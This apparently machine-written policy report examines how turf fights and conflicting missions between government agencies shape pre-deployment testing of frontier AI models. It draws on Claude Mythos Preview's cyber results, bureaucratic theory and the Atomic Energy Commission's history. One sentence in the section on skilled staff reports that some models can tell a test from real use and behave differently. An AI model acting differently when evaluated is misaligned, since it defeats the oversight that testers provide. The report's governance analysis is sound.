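# How conflicts between government agencies affect a state's ability to test AI models for danger

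## What a government needs to test an AI model, and which ministries hold it

Some governments now test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a chemical weapon. Several parts of a government can usually claim this work. Intelligence services know the threats, science and standards bodies know how to measure, economic ministries deal with AI companies, and digital ministries want hospitals and firms to use the technology. These bodies have different goals, and a full test draws on the resources of several of them.

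Governments are most concerned about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do so many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and drafting letters, that even its developer does not know everything it can do until somebody tries. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before the developer releases it. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. In the United States, the main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding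 Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. A dangerous ability that testers find before release is therefore a hazard at most, and officials who want to act on it have to justify doing so before any harm has occurred.

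### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, has the kind of abilities that testers look for. The most worrying were finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software, and developing exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to crash a program or take it over. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

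Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tested whether the model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, without training specifically for this work.

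A developer has reasons to make its product sound impressive, so outside evidence matters. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish all the steps, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

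How far Mythos Preview exceeded the trend depends on the ability measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into a single index. Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws is much less certain. Reports of serious vulnerabilities from 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, which had already been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

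Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). It has since released stronger models of the same family. Anthropic itself made the decision of April 2026, but a government that wanted to make or check such a decision would have needed more than any single ministry is likely to have.

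### The five parts of evaluation capacity

Evaluation capacity is a state's ability to get access to a model, test it competently, pass on the results and act on them. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and lists three resources that an auditor needs: capacity (staff and money), competence (expertise) and access to information. Because a state must also respond to what it finds, this report divides evaluation capacity into five parts: access to the model, skilled staff and computing power, knowledge of real threats, a way to pass on results, and authority to act.

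**Access to the model** varies in depth. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers, with little further information. With white-box access, the tester can examine the model's internal workings and receives comprehensive information about it. Grey-box access lies between the two. Shallow access and short deadlines raise the risk of a false negative, in which a dangerous model passes. Testers also need a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. Results also depend on which version is tested. Epoch AI points out that some early benchmark results for Mythos Preview came from an internal checkpoint about as strong as its rival GPT-5.5, while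 the version that partners received was much stronger.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding, so that a developer cannot pass an evaluation by giving them too little access or information.

**Skilled staff and computing power** cost money. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that expert adversarial testing of one high-risk model could occupy 10 to 100 people for a month, and that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for auditing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and its British counterpart's at almost six times as much. UK AISI let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in each network attack, and the results were still improving at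 that limit, so a tester with less computing power would have underestimated the model's abilities. Testers also need more skill as models change, because some models can now distinguish a test from real use and behave differently, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

**Knowledge of real threats** lets a government judge from a test score how dangerous a model is. Officials have to know how real networks are defended, which flaws hostile states already use, and which step in making a weapon stops most people who try. Much of this is classified, and the test questions can reveal it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists running such tests without leaking secrets as an open problem, and suggests guarantees that developers will delete the data, or testing on government hardware in secure facilities. Some of the knowledge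 can be put in a form that outsiders can handle. In October 2026, for example, Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark for government agencies, made through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

**A way to pass on results** has to serve several audiences. The developer needs enough detail to repair the model, other agencies need to know what to protect, and the public needs some basis for trusting the verdict. One report will rarely suit them all. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the software flaws it had found were still unpatched, so publishing the full results would have given attackers a list of targets.

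**Authority to act** is the power to delay a release, restrict who may use a model or attach conditions. The agencies that hold this power are often not the ones that can test models. An agency can have wide legal powers but hardly anyone able to examine a product. In a 2019 count by the legal scholar Van Loo, which Stein and colleagues reproduce, inspectors made up 98% of the combined number of inspectors and lawyers at the US Food and Drug Administration, but only 3% at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer and competition law across most of the economy.

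*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) divides the subject differently, into six areas that include verification and monitoring of the wider AI ecosystem, but it similarly calls for governments to build their own expertise and for developers to give outsiders access.

### Who holds what, and what they are rewarded for

Security services usually hold the classified knowledge, cleared staff and secure facilities. Their budgets and reputations depend on secrecy and on an advantage over adversaries. The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign systems and protects American ones, so a model that writes exploits is both a threat to it and a possible tool. Anthropic's talks with American officials about Mythos Preview covered "its offensive and defensive cyber capabilities".

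Standards bodies have measurement methods and, often, the trust of competing companies. That trust depends on neutrality. When NIST announced new testing agreements, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, described the center's work as "independent, rigorous measurement science." A standards body has good reason to publish its methods and avoid political fights, but it seldom has power over the companies whose models it tests.

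Economic ministries have regular contact with industry and, in many countries, powers over trade. They measure their success by growth. Transformer notes that the Commerce Department's mission to "create the conditions for economic growth and opportunity for all communities" could clash with CAISI's concern for safety. NIST does not fit neatly into these categories, because it is a neutral measuring body inside Commerce and answers to a secretary whose job is to promote American business.

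Digital ministries, where they exist, run the programmes that bring AI into public services and small firms, so they know who will depend on a model and what would break if it failed. Because their success depends on adoption, testing is useful to them if it reassures people, but much less useful if it delays a product they have already promised to schools or clinics.

These are tendencies that individual officials often resist, but they are hard to remove. *Key Institutional Considerations* observes that disclosure and recusal can deal with an evaluator's financial conflicts of interest, while political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. A conflict that comes from a ministry's mission is closer to the harder kind, because an official cannot set aside the ministry's purpose the way they can sell shares.

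### From the offer of access to the release decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model with the abilities of Mythos Preview and offers it to a government 30 days before giving it to anyone else. That is the longest period allowed for in the voluntary American scheme under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026. This government is invented and has one ministry or agency of each kind.

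The company first has to decide which agency to call. It probably knows the economic ministry or the standards body best, and it wants to know who else will see the model. The standards body can promise confidentiality for its own staff but not for the intelligence service, which may want a copy for purposes it will not discuss. A worried developer can offer black-box access only. In the United States, CAISI was by spring 2026 the Commerce Department's designated primary point of contact for industry on testing, yet the June order gave the design of the voluntary scheme to the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, with NIST among those they had to consult.

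Once the company agrees to hand over a version of the model without safeguards, the testing institute runs its simulated network attacks. The model takes over the whole network in some attempts. To judge whether it could do the same to a bank, the institute needs to understand real defences, which the security service knows best. The service will discuss the question only in a secure room with people who hold clearances, and half of the institute's team do not. If the service runs its own classified test, the institute cannot compare the two results.

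The tests also reveal new flaws in widely used software, and its maintainers need the details immediately to write a patch. The security service's network defenders will want to tell the maintainers, but colleagues who attack foreign networks may see a reason to keep a useful exploit secret. Other bodies know which hospitals and banks run the software, so they need at least a warning.

Next, someone has to decide whether the result meets the threshold for danger. Under the June order, the director of the NSA decides after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and the head of CISA. This gives the decision to an agency that has the classified knowledge, but it also makes it hard for the company or the testing institute to dispute the threshold, which they may not be allowed to see.

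The release decision then goes to ministers. The economic ministry can restrict the model's sale abroad, and worries that a foreign competitor will use the delay to catch up. The digital ministry has planned a public service around the model. Both ministries work from a short summary written by other agencies, and the institute, which knows the model best, has no vote. The June order expressly bars reading its scheme as authority for mandatory licensing, so the government may only be able to advise the developer, which decides whether to release the model.

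Every handover also takes time. If expert testing of one model takes a month, as Stein and colleagues assume, it fills the whole 30 days and leaves no time for disputes over clearances or thresholds. The work also continues after release. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, the first reports will go to the police, the health ministry or the cyber-defence agency. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes evaluating safety measures and spotting new risks among the uses of such reports, and the testing institute would need them to find out what its evaluation had missed.

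Not all of these difficulties come from rivalry. An institute may be slow because it lacks money or staff, and a minister may overrule the testers for party-political reasons. Dividing responsibility among agencies can also help, because a second agency with its own access may catch what the first missed, and a ministry will find it harder to hide an awkward result when another body has a copy. Theorists of bureaucracy have explained both why agencies guard their territory and how duplication can make a system safer. The cases that follow are meant to show whether dividing access, skill, threat knowledge, reporting and authority among agencies weakens a state's ability to test AI models, and under what conditions it helps.

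## Why agencies defend territory and neglect conflicting goals

The main theories of agency rivalry predate AI testing and come from studies of foresters, police officers, border guards and bus services, but the problems they describe also arise when a government tests an AI model. An agency may keep information to itself or neglect one of its own duties. Two agencies may each rely on the other to do the checking. When several ministries have to agree, each may protect only its own interests.

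### Turf

An agency's turf is the set of tasks, powers and contacts that it regards as its own and defends against other agencies. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, traced turf to the motives of officials, whom he assumed to act from self-interest at least part of the time. Some mainly want promotion, and others security. Others, whom he called advocates, are loyal to their organisation. They judge proposals fairly inside it but take its side in any conflict with outsiders. An agency can therefore fight for turf even when its staff are honest and public-spirited.

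Downs argued that every bureau tries to "stake out, defend, and expand" a territory of policy. The borders are unclear because the work of one bureau affects the work of others. Downs thought fights over these borders could be rational even when they looked petty, because an agency has good reason to want control when others can upset its plans without warning. He also thought avoiding fights could cause problems, since a bureau may choose a policy that is too narrow for the problem, or two bureaus may ignore each other although their policies depend on each other.

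*Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Downs's book on this theory, divides policy territory into zones. A bureau decides alone in its heartland and dominates the surrounding fringe, where others have some influence. Next comes no-man's land, where several bodies have influence and none dominates. Farther out are areas that another bureau dominates, and then alien territory, where the first bureau has no say. When AI testing was new, it lay in no-man's land because no ministry had done it before and several could show that it related to their work. Holden (1966) used the term "bureaucratic imperialism" for conflicts in which two or more agencies try to gain permanent control of the same jurisdiction.

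Ellison's *Autonomy in Action* describes two competing theories of what agencies want from conflicts with each other. In one, managers mainly seek more resources, and in the other, they mainly seek autonomy. The political scientist James Q. Wilson took the second view in *Bureaucracy* (1989). He argued that managers look for tasks that nobody else performs and fight organisations that try to perform theirs. In his view, they also avoid new tasks that differ much from their main mission and are wary of joint ventures.

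The two theories lead to different expectations about AI testing. An agency that wanted resources would take the job whenever money came with it, while one that wanted autonomy might refuse if it had to share the work or take directions from another body. One of Wilson's examples supports the autonomy theory. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation long concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings, even though drug work would probably have brought it a larger budget. It neglected drugs and organised crime, where cases were harder to make and the risk of scandal was greater.

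Halperin argues in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* that a foreign-policy decision which looks like a single plan may be a shaky compromise between rival parts of the government. He uses the term "organisational essence" for the dominant group's view of what their organisation's missions and capabilities should be. Officials fight hardest for whatever belongs to this essence and are often indifferent to the rest. They may even try to get rid of a growing task that takes money or people away from the essence. An air force run by combat pilots, for example, is likely to care more about fighters and bombers than about transporting the army's soldiers.

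Testing AI models is close to the core mission of a measurement institute, but it is a side task for a trade ministry. Together with Downs's account of territory, this suggests that a trade ministry could claim this work to keep a rival out, then give it few staff because nobody senior there built a career on it.

### Why some agencies cooperate anyway

Agencies sometimes cooperate instead of defending their turf. In *Friend or Foe*, Busuioc (2016) compared two European Union bodies to find the conditions under which this happens. Europol collects and analyses information on serious crime, and Frontex coordinates operations at the Union's external borders. Both work in fields where governments are protective of their sovereignty, and both depend on national services that they cannot compel to help.

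Busuioc drew on documents, earlier studies and 21 interviews with officials who worked in or with Europol and Frontex. National police forces had been reluctant to give Europol information since its creation and preferred to deal with each other directly. According to a 2008 House of Lords report that Busuioc cites, up to 80% of two-country exchanges took place outside Europol's formal systems. National border services, by contrast, gave Frontex information, staff and equipment and asked for more joint operations.

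Busuioc attributes the difference to reputation. An agency's power and survival depend on whether the people who matter to it believe that it does something useful that no one else does. Police forces earn that belief by solving cases, and one interviewee said that the hero in law enforcement is "the guy who solves the case". A force that gives Europol a list of names and telephone numbers may find a few months later that Europol has solved the case and taken the credit.

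Border guards are in a different position. People who cross an unguarded border in Greece may later ask for asylum in Sweden, so the Swedish authorities need the Greek ones to succeed. During a Frontex operation, the host country stays in command and other countries lend it officers. Frontex can't claim the result, and the help makes the host look more competent. Cooperation is therefore likely to work when it strengthens an agency's reputation without threatening its special role. An agency will resist cooperation that creates a rival, and it will usually skip cooperation that hardly affects its reputation, because that still takes time and reduces its control.

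Two cases cannot settle the matter, and both may have other explanations. Police have a reason for secrecy unrelated to credit, since a leaked file can ruin an undercover operation, and some border services were so overwhelmed that they had little choice but to accept help. Many of the statements about police motives also come from people at Europol, who are hardly neutral. A planned change to Frontex is a better check because it concerned the same agency and the same field. When the Union considered giving Frontex its own border guards, national officials objected that it might take over their work, and one expected the tension around Europol to develop around Frontex too. But objections to a plan are weaker evidence than a refusal to share would have been.

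Europol publicised its successes to win over the police. Busuioc thinks this may have made the police more protective, because each success suggested that Europol could take their cases. Similarly, if an AI testing institute publishes a finding under its own name that relies on an intelligence service's knowledge of real threats, the service may withhold information next time.

*Turf Wars*, by Herrera and Ting, models these choices mathematically. In the model, one agency owns an issue and decides whether to let others work on it. Sharing makes the joint work more productive but starts a competition for a fixed prize, such as a budget or public credit. Each agency knows only its own ability, so the decision to share may also reveal how able the owner is. An agency may therefore also consider whether asking for help would make it look weak.

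Reuben and co-authors tested a model of turf wars in a laboratory experiment, which confirmed its main predictions. Collaboration did not consistently rise or fall as the agents became more productive or the rewards grew. It is therefore unsafe to assume that high stakes will make ministries cooperate on AI or make them fight over it.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a department joins a project because it cares about the result or because it wants influence. Finke (2020), in *Turf wars in government administration*, proposes a test and applies it to policy proposals of the European Commission. Finke expects departments to cooperate efficiently if they care about the quality of policy and to waste resources if they are competing for turf. For AI testing, one could check whether a ministry joins the work where it has something to contribute or insists on attending every meeting.

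### Two goals in one agency

Governments can avoid a turf fight by giving both goals to one agency, but the agency then has to divide its effort between them. A mission conflict is a clash between goals, either inside one agency or between agencies that share a task. The standard account of conflict inside one agency is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. It describes a principal, such as an employer, who gives several tasks to an agent, such as an employee, and cannot fully observe the agent's work.

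Suppose an employer pays an employee for each unit of measured output on two tasks, and an hour of work is equally tiring on both. The employee will work on both only if the pay rates are equal, because otherwise every hour earns more on the better-paid task. If nobody can measure the second task, the employer cannot reward it, and any bonus on the first draws all the effort there. For example, a school that pays teachers for test scores may get higher scores but less of everything the tests leave out. An employer who cares about both tasks may do better to pay a fixed wage and rely on the employee's willingness to do some work without a bonus.

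In the model, two tasks are complements if work on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if work on one makes the other harder. An agent does complements well together but has a reason to avoid a task that makes its other tasks harder.

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies this analysis to American federal agencies. Congress is the principal, and it rewards and punishes agencies through budgets, powers and unpleasant hearings. An agency is most likely to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and conflicts with one that is easier to measure. This can happen even if the agency is neither lazy nor too close to the industry it oversees, and even if its officials want exactly what Congress wants. Congress cannot be sure that they do, so it rewards the results it can see, and the agency shifts its effort toward those results.

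Ministers can count new companies, exports and product launches, but they cannot easily count the accidents that safety testing prevents. Testing also takes time and may delay a launch.

The following illustration uses invented numbers. An agency has 100 staff-days to divide between promoting a technology and checking its safety. If it spends *x* days on promotion, it gains 3√*x* in credit with its minister and the industry. The remaining days earn it √(100 − *x*) from safety. Because of the square roots, each extra day on a task adds less than the day before. The 3 means that promotion earns three times as much credit as safety for the same effort. The agency does best where one more day would add equally much to either task:

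3 / (2√*x*) = 1 / (2√(100 − *x*))

This gives 9(100 − *x*) = *x*, so the agency spends 90 days on promotion and 10 on safety. A threefold difference in credit therefore produces a ninefold difference in time. If the minister valued and rewarded the two tasks equally, the agency would spend 50 days on each. Safety output would then be √50, or about 7.1, instead of √10, or about 3.2.

In the same example, mission conflict differs from a shortage of money because a larger budget would not change the share of time spent on safety. With 200 staff-days, the agency would spend 20 on safety, twice as many as before but still a tenth of its time. It would need 500 staff-days before it spent 50 on safety. This result depends on the two tasks being substitutes. If the agency expected an accident to wipe out the credit it had earned from promotion, it would spend more time on safety without being told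 to.

An agency could address the problem by finding better ways to measure the neglected goal, but Biber gives several reasons why it often will not. Some things are too expensive or too subjective to measure. Government pay is usually modest, so agencies rely on a clear mission to attract good staff, and people who joined for that mission may have little interest in measuring something else. An agency may also have hired from one profession for decades before the legislature added the new goal.

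Biber's main example is the US Forest Service. Congress told it in 1960 to manage its land for recreation and wildlife as well as timber and water, and added more detailed environmental duties in 1976. Timber harvests still rose through the late 1970s and 1980s. Biologists warned in the 1970s that logging old forests was harming species such as the spotted owl, but the service was slow to collect information about these species. Employees surveyed in 1990 thought the service concentrated heavily on timber.

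The service may simply have been obeying politicians, since congressional appropriations committees and President Reagan were pressing for more timber. Biber accepts that this pressure was real but also points to causes inside the service, including its staff's professional training and the way it shaped new recruits. The evidence fits both explanations, and the case shows how hard it is to separate an agency's own preferences from those of the politicians who fund it. Studies of AI testing face the same difficulty whenever a government that wants growth also funds a weak testing agency.

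### Splitting an agency, or setting another to watch it

As a remedy, economists and political scientists most often propose giving each goal to a separate agency. The US immigration service, for example, had to serve immigrants and also enforce the law against them, until Congress replaced it with three agencies in 2002. A new agency can recruit people who care about the neglected goal, and it has no easier goal to pursue instead.

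Biber doubts that splitting conflicting goals between agencies often works. Some goals are too closely connected, and it would be silly to give logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land to four agencies. They would have to coordinate constantly, and any body set up to coordinate them would have to balance the same goals the government had just separated. Lee (2019) adds that a government could give each agency one core mission in two ways, and that both have drawbacks. An agency could keep several duties but put one first, in which case it would pay selective attention to the others. Or Congress could hand each new problem to a different agency.

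Two works qualify the case for splitting. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* supports the main complaint. It found that staff in agencies with conflicting relationships are less certain how their work connects to the agency's goals, which helps explain why these agencies are less likely to achieve them. But according to the same paper, separating the missions can cause coordination failures, and putting some goals first can lead to neglect of the rest. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that one agency with competing missions can do better than two when the tasks need coordination. Coordination is needed most in the cases where confusion about priorities does the most harm.

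Whether to separate the two jobs depends on how much they share. An AI tester and an office that promotes the AI industry both need good relations with the same companies, and a tester that leaves the economic ministry may lose contacts that took years to build. But their daily work overlaps little, since running a simulated cyberattack doesn't involve negotiating a trade deal. That is a reason to separate them, and it doesn't apply to forest managers.

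A government can also keep conflicting goals in one agency and have a second agency monitor it. Biber describes monitors ranging from lobbyists, which can comment on decisions but not stop them, to regulators. The US Fish and Wildlife Service acts as a regulator when it reviews other agencies' projects for harm to endangered species, and private groups can enforce the law protecting those species in court. A regulator protects the neglected goal better than a lobbyist does, but brings delay and lawsuits. An AI testing institute that can only advise ministers is a lobbyist in this sense, however good its tests are.

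### When a second tester helps

Asking one agency to watch another creates overlap, meaning that two or more agencies hold authority over the same activity. *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), by the political scientist Martin Landau, argues against the common view among reformers that overlap is waste. Redundancy here means overlap that lowers the chance of failure because one agency can catch what another misses.

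Landau took the argument from engineering. If a machine stops whenever any one of its parts fails, adding parts makes it less reliable. Back-up parts have the opposite effect. If each fails with probability *p*, and they fail independently, then all *n* of them fail with probability *pⁿ*. Each extra back-up reduces the remaining risk by the same proportion, so a reliable system can consist of rather unreliable parts.

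Downs had already given a reason why this applies to government. Officials distort the information they pass up to their superiors, usually to make it more optimistic and closer to what the superiors want, and the distortion tends to grow with every level. A minister with only one channel cannot detect it, so Downs thought duplicate channels were necessary, although they looked inefficient.

Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) examined whether duplication between agencies is useful by studying public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area, Minneapolis–St Paul and Washington. In Minneapolis–St Paul, two public bodies disagreed about how to move people and challenged each other's plans. Their rivalry gave politicians more choices, and more criticism of each choice, than a single planning body would probably have offered. Bendor's cases support the view that duplication can be useful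 even when it results from an unplanned turf fight. They do not show how often this happens, and a bad bus plan is easier to notice than a dangerous ability in an AI model.

Michael Ting replied to the engineering argument for redundancy in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003). A back-up pump works the same whether or not there is another pump, but agencies know about each other and can change how hard they work. If one success is enough for everybody, each agency may leave the effort to the other, and in Ting's model two agencies can then do worse than one. Redundancy is most useful to a political leader when none of the agencies shares the leader's aims. A government therefore gains less from adding a second AI tester if its first is committed and competent than if its first would prefer not to find dangers.

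A second example, also with invented numbers, combines these arguments. A model has a dangerous ability that a competent tester with everything they need misses 20% of the time. In the second and third rows of the table, there is also a 10% chance that the developer withholds something every tester needs, in which case nobody finds the danger.

| Situation | One tester misses | Two testers both miss |
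|---|---|---|
| Testers fail independently | 20% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |
| Developer withholds what both need in 10% of cases | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 28% | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 13.6% |
| As above, and each of the two slackens to a 40% miss rate | 28% | 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 24.4% |

The second tester still halves the risk in the middle row. The joint miss rate is 13.6%, because both testers fail whenever the developer withholds something. An official who knew only that each tester misses 28% of dangers, and multiplied the two figures, would expect about 8%. Better access would lower the miss rate more than adding further testers, which could never bring it below 10%.

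In the last row, almost all the benefit has disappeared, although the government pays for two testers. If each became so lax that it missed more than about 45% of dangers, two would be worse than one. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. If each tester wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and either can hold up a release, the two together will hold up 19% of harmless models.

The value of a second tester depends on how independent it is from the first. Two institutes that receive the same restricted version of a model from the same company, and use the same public test questions, are closer to one tester than to two. An intelligence service and a science institute are more likely to make different mistakes because they have different knowledge and staff. They are also more likely to fight over territory, so the differences that make the second tester useful also make cooperation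 harder.

### Reaching one decision

Several agencies may test a model, but the government can make only one decision about its release. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi use the term "shared regulatory space" for a field in which several agencies each hold part of the authority. They distinguish four arrangements: agencies may perform the same function, handle related but separate parts of a larger task, or have different duties that affect each other in practice, or one agency may be legally required to get another's agreement before it acts.

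Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies rarely removes the problem, because the boundaries between tasks reappear inside the merged body or between it and other agencies. They prefer requiring the existing agencies to consult each other, sign formal agreements or issue rules jointly. The US president can also push them to coordinate. These tools take staff time, but each agency keeps its expertise.

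It is doubtful that such tools can overcome turf battles, which scholars regard as a major obstacle to coordination inside national governments (Bach, 2016). National authorities were legally required to cooperate with both Europol and Frontex, but they did so willingly only with Frontex. A written agreement is more likely to settle who sends which document to whom than to make agencies willing to send it.

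Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studied the West German federal ministries, described what happens when ministries have to agree but keep their own goals. In positive coordination, which he discusses in *Games Real Actors Could Play* (1994), they search together through all their options for the best overall result. This takes a lot of work, since four ministries with five options each would have 625 combinations to consider. The ministries therefore usually fall back on negative coordination, in which one drafts a policy and the others check only whether it harms their own interests. Each can veto a draft that harms it without having to suggest a better one.

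Negative coordination usefully prevents one ministry from damaging another's work. But a veto can only remove options, so the result moves closer to doing nothing as more ministries take part. Vetoes therefore favour release where the law lets a developer release an AI model unless the government acts, and delay where the developer needs permission first. The same dispute between an economic ministry and a security service could thus expose the public to a dangerous model in one country and keep a harmless one off the market in another.

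Governments often respond by naming a lead agency to coordinate the others on a shared task. A lead agency without the power to overrule them can call meetings and circulate drafts, but it has to take disputes to someone more senior. Downs stated as a law that unrestrained conflict at one level of a hierarchy shifts power upwards. A president or cabinet can then settle the matter, but they have little time and depend on what the quarrelling agencies tell them. Downs also observed that any attempt to control one complex organisation tends to create another, so the lead agency may itself start competing for territory.

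### Predictions for the cases

The theories lead to five predictions about the parts of evaluation capacity, which range from access to a model to the authority to act on a result. For each prediction, some evidence would instead support a simpler explanation, such as money, staffing or party politics.

1. An agency that both promotes and polices a technology will give policing the smaller share of its people and time, and the share will shrink when politicians demand faster growth. A larger budget will increase the amount of safety work but leave its share roughly unchanged. If the share recovers as soon as money arrives, the agency was short of money and mission conflict was not the main cause.

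2. Agencies will pass information to bodies that cannot take their credit or their tasks, and will keep it from bodies that can. An order to share will have little effect unless it also changes who gets the credit. An agency that is equally secretive towards everybody probably has some other reason, such as classification rules or too few staff to answer requests.

3. A second tester will find what the first missed if it has its own access to the technology and its own reasons to look. Two testers that depend on the same developer, or on each other, will tend to miss the same things. The prediction is wrong if dependent testers regularly correct each other, or if independent ones add nothing.

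4. Where ministries disagree and the lead agency cannot overrule them, the government will act late and choose something that none of them minds. It will usually leave in place whatever the law prescribes when nobody acts. A weak lead agency that persuades a powerful ministry to accept a real loss would be evidence against this, unless a president or prime minister had stepped in first.

5. Developers will share less with a tester if they expect it to pass the material to an agency with a different purpose. This extends Busuioc's argument from agencies to companies and is the least certain of the five. A company may give an intelligence service more than it gives a neutral institute if the service offers something in return, such as warnings about foreign hackers.

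## The US Atomic Energy Commission: one agency promoting and policing reactors, 1946 to 1975

From 1954 until January 1975, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and decided which reactors were safe enough to run. It also paid for much of the research that could show whether those decisions were correct. Its history therefore tests the prediction that an agency with both jobs will put less effort into policing than promotion. Congress later separated the two jobs, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island showed some of the limits of separating them.

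### One commission with three tasks

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run the government's near-monopoly on nuclear technology, which was used mainly for weapons. A 1954 act let private companies build and own reactors. It required the AEC to encourage these companies, keep making weapons and protect the public from radiation. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) judge that these tasks proved incompatible in a single agency. Both were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's licensing work in 1975.

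Congress passed the 1954 act more because of the Cold War than because of any shortage of electricity. Officials feared that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian reactors, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, kept pressing for faster progress. Power companies were interested but worried about the cost. The AEC wanted rules that would protect the public without deterring the companies.

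The AEC licensed reactors in two steps. A company could start building once the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and could leave the remaining questions until it applied for an operating licence. An outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), reviewed each application but had no veto. When a group of power companies applied in 1956 to build a fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, the AEC granted the permit despite the panel's reservations. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in October 1966, after pieces of metal installed as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant.

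### The accident study that the AEC withheld

In 1957 the AEC published WASH-740, a study that estimated the worst reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Congress then passed the Price-Anderson Act, under which the government and private insurers would cover $560 million of damage from any one accident. The act applied to plants licensed before August 1967. In 1964 Chet Holifield, a member of the Joint Committee, asked the AEC to update the study before it requested an extension of the act.

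In the NRC's *Dilemma over Disasters*, J. Samuel Walker describes how scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory then calculated what would happen if a large reactor melted, its safety systems failed and the building around it had a large hole. Reactors had grown since 1957, so the results were worse. One estimate was 45,000 deaths, and the scientists then decided to leave out casualties. They projected $17 billion in damage and serious contamination of 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres.

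AEC officials hoped that a low probability would make these figures less alarming. A contractor examined 1,500 reactor-years of operation and could say with 95% confidence only that the chance of a catastrophe was at most one in 500 per reactor per year. If the chance were one in 500, the probability of no catastrophe in 1,500 reactor-years would be (1 − 1/500)¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. The record was too short to rule out a risk just below that level, which would mean a catastrophe roughly every five years in a country with 100 reactors. Clifford Beck, the deputy director of regulation, who led the study, also cited expert opinion that the chance might be as low as one in a billion.

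The AEC now had a problem whichever way it presented the study. Frightening figures would help opponents of nuclear power, especially the coal industry, while reassuring ones would suggest that reactor owners didn't need government insurance. Beck showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's association, which wanted to keep the details from the public. Commissioner John Palfrey argued for publication, pointing out that the AEC was treating the risk as small enough to impose on large populations but too large for the companies to bear.

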